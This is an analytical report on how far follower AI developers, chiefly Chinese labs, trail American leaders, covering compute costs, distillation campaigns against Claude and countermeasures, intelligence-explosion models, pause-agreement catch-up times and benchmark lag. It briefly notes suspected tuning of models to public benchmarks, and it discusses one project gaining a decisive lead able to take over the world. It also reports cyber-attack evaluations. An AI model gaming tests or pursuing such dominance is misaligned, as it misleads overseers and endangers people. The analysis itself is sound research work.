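The table covers only the cost of computing for one successful run. A newcomer also has to pay for researchers, data and experiments, and these costs may not fall at the same rate. The newcomer gets the full hardware saving only if somebody will sell it the latest chips, and the software saving only if it learns the better methods.

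Some of the software saving also depends on access to a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute someone else had already used to train the teacher.

Other improvements mainly help developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, a modern version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models. If it does hold, a laboratory with a small budget gains less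 than the average figures suggest.

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year and the cost of those runs 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If a frontier run costs $100 million today, on that trend it will cost $350 million next year and over $1.2 billion the year after. With cheaper compute and a threefold yearly software gain, a late entrant could match today's model in two years for about $5 million and still be unable to afford a new frontier model.

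The same arithmetic shows how long a shortage of compute would delay a follower. If a follower knows all the leader's methods but has only a tenth of the compute the leader used, and its compute stays fixed, it has to wait until software progress cuts the requirement tenfold. That takes a year at Epoch AI's best guess, about two years if the yearly gain is threefold, and seven months if it is fiftyfold. The wait is shorter if the follower's compute is growing.

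### DeepSeek R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. The release alarmed investors in American technology companies because it suggested that a Chinese laboratory could match the leading models for about $5.6 million.

The cost of about $6 million attributed to R1 comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. The company multiplied the roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time in V3's final training by an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. The total leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Abiri compares the $6 million with roughly $100 million for R1's American competitors, while acknowledging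 that DeepSeek's overall development cost was probably much higher. The comparison gives some indication of how efficient the final training was, but a government would need far more than $6 million to build a laboratory like DeepSeek.

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it also excludes the true cost of data the company acquired by distilling American models. But many of the models it lists as teachers of R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after R1. They may have helped with later versions, but they can't have contributed to the original versions. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have.

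DeepSeek's R1 changed how other developers behaved. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, and Google began to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. DeepSeek had released R1's weights, and several Chinese companies followed its example, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed.

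DeepSeek's near-parity didn't last. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points at R1's release to about 9 by November 2025. These figures are read from a chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank that focuses on technological competition.

### Does copying erase a lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a lead in AI leaks to rivals within months. He is arguing against giving up safety rules to get ahead, which makes sense only if the lead lasts. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Yet Chinese models came much closer to American ones that year, which he attributes to cheaper computing, open research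 and the movement of staff. He also doubts that export controls help much, citing a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation.

His evidence on costs is strong, but it concerns capabilities that the leader already had. He notes that the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, similarly find that the price of a given test score falls fivefold to tenfold a year. This greatly benefits customers who are happy with last year's performance, but a rival laboratory still needs a great deal of compute to match this year's.

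Epoch AI examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up. It could overtake the leader by inventing better methods faster, but most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, so the leader can try more ideas. Copying the leader's methods takes time. Even if the follower understood a new model on the day of its release, its own training run might take three months, during which the leader would advance further. Copying doesn't remove the need for research compute either. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

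Distillation looks more promising because it helps the weaker laboratory more than the stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without eliminating it. A threefold saving, for example, would still leave the follower with a more than threefold disadvantage. Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this guess is thin, and another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could invalidate it.

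Anthropic makes the same case more forcefully. It argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, and that finding them takes compute. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI reached much the same view.

Whether a late entrant can catch up through leaks depends on its goal. Leaks give it a good chance of reaching any fixed capability, even if export controls hold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continues, limits on compute may eventually stop preventing a given dangerous capability, because a single consumer chip could be enough to train a model that has it. Keeping level with the leader is much harder, because the follower must copy faster than the leader improves.

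### How much Chinese progress came from distillation?

Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up, and most of those making confident claims have a stake in the answer. The American security agencies describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. Washington uses its claim to justify restrictions, while Chinese developers naturally want credit for their own work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the official disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

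The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which counted exchanges between its Claude models and accounts it linked to Chinese companies. Nobody outside the company has verified the counts, and they cover different periods.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks, reasoning as an agent |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |
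| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, estimates in his newsletter, Interconnects, how much the three smaller totals might have helped. He judges DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. MiniMax and Moonshot together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. That much data could have improved their models noticeably. He still doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor. Turning another model's answers into useful training data is itself a research problem, and training on copied answers sometimes makes a model worse.

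Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The security agencies later repeated the charge. But Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. He thinks that distillation helps most when a laboratory moves into a new field, and that its share of the total gain is shrinking as reinforcement learning expands.

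K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign that it was trained on Claude's answers. British and American government testers found that it scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation, which is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, or K3 may lag as a weaker laboratory's models usually do.

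Companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distill because they lack good data, while laboratories inside big technology companies can use their parent company's data. If so, a ban on distillation would hurt MiniMax more than Alibaba. But Anthropic attributes by far the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, so having plenty of data evidently doesn't remove the incentive to distill.

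To predict the future gap, it matters less how much past progress came from copying than what would happen if the copying stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's home-grown capabilities from those that depend on the United States, for example through smuggled chips or the use of American models in research. If much of China's progress depends on the United States, a slowdown in American progress would also slow China's. If Chinese laboratories copy mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts to write training data, they could replace much of what they lost by paying those experts.

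### Closing the routes in 2026

American companies and officials spent much of 2026 trying to make copying harder. The security agencies advised developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, to share evidence with one another, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures by September. At the end of that month, OpenAI added its own accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

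These measures will probably make copying harder but not stop it. Chinese developers reach American models through resellers that disguise where requests come from. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. Martindale notes that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their best models.

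A company can avoid distillation by not selling access, because rivals need to query a model to distil it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. But holding a model back also reduces the leader's income and the feedback it gets from wide use, both of which could widen its lead.

Leaders also publish less about their methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training data. Epoch AI now finds too little public data on the compute used in later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, to estimate a trend. Hiding a model's reasoning removes some of the most useful material for distillation. Security against theft is harder to judge from outside, but it matters more as the other routes close, because stealing a model would get around all these restrictions.

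Some Chinese laboratories are becoming more secretive too. Anthropic observed in May that they seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, and Epoch AI had noticed Alibaba moving toward this a month earlier. Secrecy protects their work from American competitors, but it also affects countries that have no frontier laboratory and have relied on free Chinese models. A European developer that could once start from the best Chinese model would have to use an older one or pay for much more of the training itself.

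## Why the gap could widen as AI matures, and how fast

When progress speeds up, the capability gap between a leader and a follower can widen even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Laboratories now use AI to speed up their own research, so how fast the gap could widen depends on how well that works.

### What eight months is worth

Suppose a follower is eight months behind in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If the leader's effective compute doubles every six months, the leader has 2^(8/6), or about 2.5, times as much as the follower. If it doubles every two months, the leader has 16 times as much with the same lag.

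| Leader's doubling time | Ratio at an eight-month lag | Lag that keeps the ratio at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.3 | 32 months |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | 4.6 | 4.8 months |
| 2 months | 16 | 2.6 months |
| 1 month | 256 | 1.3 months |

The doubling times are illustrative, but 3.6 months is close to the recent pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that the effective compute used for AI development has been growing roughly tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

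If the leader's doubling time fell from six months to two, the follower would have to cut its lag from eight months to under three to keep the ratio at 2.5. A frontier training run alone can take that long, so the follower would have to learn the leader's methods before the leader released a model, or find a way to train much faster.

The 16-fold ratio compares the effective compute that the two countries put into their models. Having 16 times as much doesn't make a model 16 times as useful, and the practical difference depends on the task.

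### Where the gap settles

Copying limits how far the gap can grow. Let *g* be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, and let *e* be the leader's extra growth, meaning how much faster its own research advances than the follower's would without any copying. If copying alone would halve the log gap every *h* years, then

d*g*/d*t* = *e* − (ln 2/*h*)·*g*

The gap stops widening when leakage to the follower offsets the leader's extra growth. This happens at *g* = *e*·*h*/ln 2, where *g* is the natural log of the ratio between leader and follower, *e* is the leader's extra annual growth, and *h* is the gap's half-life in years. RAND's equation for a fading technology gap has the same form. With a half-life of one year, the ratio settles near 2.7 if extra growth is 0.7 a year, and near 57 if extra growth is four times that. These numbers are illustrative too, since nobody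 has measured the half-life.

The time lag can shrink temporarily even while the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows. Suppose that the leader's capability at first doubles every six months, and that research in both countries then becomes four times as fast while copying stays as slow as before. The lag starts at about nine months, falls to about three months roughly three months after the change, and eventually returns to about nine. It falls because the leader made so much of its progress recently. In those first three months the ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.6, and a year after the change it is about 12. A government watching the lag could easily conclude that its programme was working while its position was getting worse.

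Much therefore depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. If it did, and the half-life fell from a year to three months, the ratio would stay at 2.7 and the lag would settle at about two months. AI can help a follower reconstruct a method or turn a stronger model's answers into training data, but it does less to speed up hiring, smuggling or building data centres. The equation also overstates how fast a follower can copy when the gap is large. At a ratio of 57, it implies that copying alone multiplies the follower's capability about 16 times a year, which a country short of chips would struggle to achieve.

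### Steady progress, acceleration or a ceiling

On a steady path, the doubling time, the lag and the ratio all stay the same, so a late entrant can plan for them. If the leader's effective compute doubles every six months, it will be 64 times today's level by the time a three-year programme delivers. Early evidence of a steady path would be that each generation of models takes about as long as the last, and that developers need more staff and chips every year to keep up the pace.

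If progress accelerates, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With doublings every two months, the frontier would move about 260,000-fold in those three years, and a plan to match today's best model would barely help a late entrant catch up. The first sign would be software improving faster than the growth in staff and compute could explain. Developers might see this well before the public does, because they can use a new model for research before they release it. Outsiders might even see the lag shrink for a while, as in the calculation above.

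The leader could also reach a ceiling, where further effort gains it little and others catch up. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), uses this possibility to argue that one AI system need not end up dominant. The early signs would be that larger training runs yield smaller gains and followers' new models do nearly as well as the leader's on hard, practical work. The lag could remain long but matter very little. With a doubling time of two years, a country eight months behind faces a ratio of only 1.3. Flat test scores alone would be poor evidence of a ceiling, because scores level off once models can answer nearly all of a test's questions, even if the models keep improving.

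Progress could also move from one path to another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already runs at half a chip's maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double its efficiency. A late entrant might survive a growth spurt if it ended before the leader had used its advantage to do lasting damage.

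### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

The most extreme form of acceleration doesn't need any new chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that AI can do every task in AI research and that the supply of chips then stops growing. The chips that trained the model can run a huge number of copies of it, probably equivalent to millions of top researchers, which gives progress a large initial boost. Progress then keeps accelerating if the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

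Eth and Davidson express the result of that race as *r*, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Their example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Taken literally, this would mean an infinite number of doublings within eight months, but in practice physical limits would stop the process at some point.

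Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each one takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. If the first takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from past research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Most of their figures come from earlier work by Epoch AI.

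| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 (very rough) |

These figures mostly leave out gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it does it. Eth and Davidson add a rough allowance for such gains, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. This range spans the threshold, so the historical data can't settle whether an explosion would happen.

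Later estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold or just above it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Forethought's follow-up uses a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last, even if researchers never duplicated one another's work. Software would have to improve about a thousandfold before progress was three times as fast as at the start.

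The follow-up gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. It also assumes a ceiling on efficiency, somewhere between a million and 10 quadrillion times that of the first fully automated system. It notes that the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork and that the exact numbers deserve little confidence. Its middle estimate would still matter to a follower. If the leader automates its research eight months before the follower and makes three years of progress in the first year at an even pace, it will have made two years of progress when the follower automates. If each year of progress multiplies effective compute by ten, the leader will then be 100 times ahead, compared with 4.6 times at the old pace.

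### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

A million AI researchers might achieve very little without compute to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the main attempt to test this objection with data from leading laboratories. It estimates how easily research labour can replace compute. In the baseline version, the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion is possible. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. There, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data on compute and wages are limited.

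Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could check experiments for errors before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little training. But they accept that relying on such workarounds would probably slow progress, and that past researchers may have needed each increase in compute to open up a new set of easy discoveries. The experiments described in the previous section support this last concern, because newer designs gained most at larger scales.

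Training time is another obstacle, because a new generation of AI researchers can't start work until its training run has finished. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of any gain in training efficiency to shorten runs and the rest to improve the model. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. They think training time would delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it.

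The last few human tasks could matter even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can become more efficient at the tasks it already does, or it can take over tasks from people. When tasks are interdependent, efficiency alone brings smaller and smaller gains, so a lasting acceleration requires the human share of tasks to keep shrinking. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it addresses only part of the objection.

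The dispute over whether experiments or research labour limits AI progress affects what a late entrant should buy. If frontier-scale experiments set the pace, the country with the most chips has an advantage, but progress is slow enough for others to build up their own computing capacity. If AI research labour can largely replace experiments, the leader could pull away within a year. Even then, the AI researchers would need chips to run on, so a follower couldn't make up for a lack of chips with clever software alone.

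### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI now does much of the work at leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, compiled the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

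Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller, if checking AI's work uses up much of the time saved. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

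Cunningham and colleagues try to measure each step of the feedback loop in which a better model raises research productivity, which speeds up software progress and so improves the next model. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, on which Chinese models were about 9 points behind in November 2025. For progress to accelerate without more staff or compute, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents arrived.

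By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. Their model implies that even at 60%, if staff and compute kept growing as before, the loop would eventually make software progress about two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. With each point adding 9% to researchers' productivity, a 9-point lead would make the leader's researchers roughly twice as productive as the follower's if each side used only its own models. In practice, Chinese laboratories also use American models, which reduces the difference.

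The 9% figure is a rough calculation from reports by people whose employers sell the tools. The threshold is uncertain too, because laboratories don't publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The estimate still suggests that AI research was not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way in September 2026, but it gives little assurance that this will remain true in 2027.

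An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where it can test results quickly, without improving as much at work that drives the economy. Chan and colleagues cite biology as a field that may have to rely on slow and costly real-world feedback. The leader's advantage in research and coding could then grow much faster than its advantage in medicine or manufacturing.

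### A decisive lead from gradual progress

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses history to argue that a decisive lead is possible without any such explosion. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and he thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the industrial revolution, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years. Technology projects often have leads of that size.

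In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The leader has the most secrets, so it makes discoveries slightly faster and adds to its secrets faster than anyone else, even if it isn't more innovative than the rest of the world combined. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Assuming gradual but very fast progress, he put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

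Critics objected that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would lose income to those that sold theirs. Kokotajlo answered that investors or governments could support it for several years, which seems right given how much money AI companies have since raised. Critics also raised the possibility of a coalition of rivals. He replied that its members would find it hard to share research, because AI progress depends on rare talented people talking face to face. That reply is less convincing now that frontier research needs vast numbers of chips, which a coalition can pool or withhold.

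Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps both projects, the leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the 20th century.

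Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive lead was possible. A reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, which does grow, and he agreed that this might be a better model. The correction also assumes that most progress is public. Leading laboratories now publish less, and a laboratory whose own AI systems did most of its research would get much less of its progress from public research. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead.

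### How long the leader could stand still

Neither the lag nor the ratio measures how long a follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calls this catch-up time and distinguishes it from the capability gap and the calendar lag. The paper examines whether two rival powers could agree to pause AI development. Catch-up time matters there because a country that pauses needs to know how long it has to respond if the other one cheats.

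In his model, the follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. While the leader keeps moving at a steady speed, the gap settles where its extra speed equals what leaks, as in the calculation above, though Gan uses a capability index that runs from 0 to 1 instead of logarithms. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy every month and must rely more on its own research. With a constant research speed, the catch-up time is

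*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is how much faster the follower was advancing through copying than through its own research when the leader stopped. A follower six months behind that gets 80% of its progress from copying needs about 12 months to catch up.

Gan's full simulation starts with that six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, which he takes from scenario writers at the AI Futures Project. These figures imply that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. When both sides race at full speed, the leader stays ahead. When both pause, the capability gap doesn't change, but both sides keep accumulating chips, so a follower that secretly resumes work after two years can catch up in less than half the time it would have needed at the start.

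| Follower, six months behind | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on copying (baseline) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Own research at 27% of the leader's level | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| Own research at 42% of the leader's level | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| Leader's compute, no copying | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

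As the catch-up time falls, the two countries need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's baseline, this monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs behind these figures for illustration and doesn't present the figures as forecasts. The fall in catch-up time is a more robust result because it depends only on a frozen gap and a growing supply of chips.

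The baseline follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. By Abiri's figure, China had about a tenth of America's AI computing infrastructure, so the baseline probably exaggerates how long China would need to catch up. In Gan's model, having about 7% of the leader's compute raises a follower's research to 27% of the leader's level, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to nine. Followers with the same lag can therefore have very different prospects, depending on how much research they can do once there is nothing left to copy.

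## How far behind the followers are, as measured from 2023 to 2026

Gan's follower starts six months behind the leader, which is close to most estimates of China's actual lag. But estimates made in 2026 range from two to ten months, including estimates of both two and eight months for the same Chinese model. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and how they count the time.

### Turning test scores into months

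To calculate a lag, an analyst scores all the models on one capability scale, then finds when the leader first reached the score of the follower's best model. The lag is the time that has passed since then.

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models were seven months behind on average up to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then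 14 months old. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

A follower's lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score hadn't changed. A lag measured on release day therefore makes the follower look closer to the leader than a daily average does.

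Small changes in a score can also move the lag by months, because the leader's record rises in steps. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, about two points below o3. In the 2026 data, it scores 146.5, less than one point below o3, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. That revision alone cuts DeepSeek's lag in December 2025 from more than seven months to about four.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, borrows its method from exam design. To rate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated 35 models as students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the model's chance of solving the task is

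p_ij = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

In item response theory, a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Because the method also estimates how hard each test was, it can compare models that were given different tests. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

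On a capability scale where 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. This estimate holds only if a single score describes a model well. For a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking, the overall score would be misleading in both fields.

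### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found its performance closer to GPT-5's, which was about eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
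| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are not public. When a test is public, a developer may train on the questions, sometimes by accident because they have spread across the web, or keep adjusting the model until its score rises. V4 Pro's weaker results on held-out tests suggest that something like this happened.

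But the difficulty of the tests matters too. All three models get nearly everything right on PUMaC, so a better model can't score much higher. Secrecy can't explain the whole difference, because V4 Pro also trails badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI took from a platform run by Arizona State University.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so its findings deserve the same scrutiny as DeepSeek's. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model doing so. It estimates from about 110 such measurements that open models are four to six months behind on public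 tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Some of that difference may come from the testing. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models reach high scores early. Both problems would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. The lag could still be longer in real work than on either kind of test, because large American laboratories get more feedback from business customers, but the analysis presents this as speculation.

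### Kimi K3 and uneven ability

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it performed comparably to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). On the usual public benchmarks, K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, noticed some brittleness and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, so he may be biased, but government testers soon found a large weakness in one field.

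CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries first to crash the program, then to read and change its memory, and finally to run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker take over. K3 reached the final step on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's overall score of 32% came entirely from the earlier steps, which are of limited use to someone who needs a working attack. Because the test covered only 41 flaws, K3's true success rate at the final step could still be as high as about 7%.

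The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

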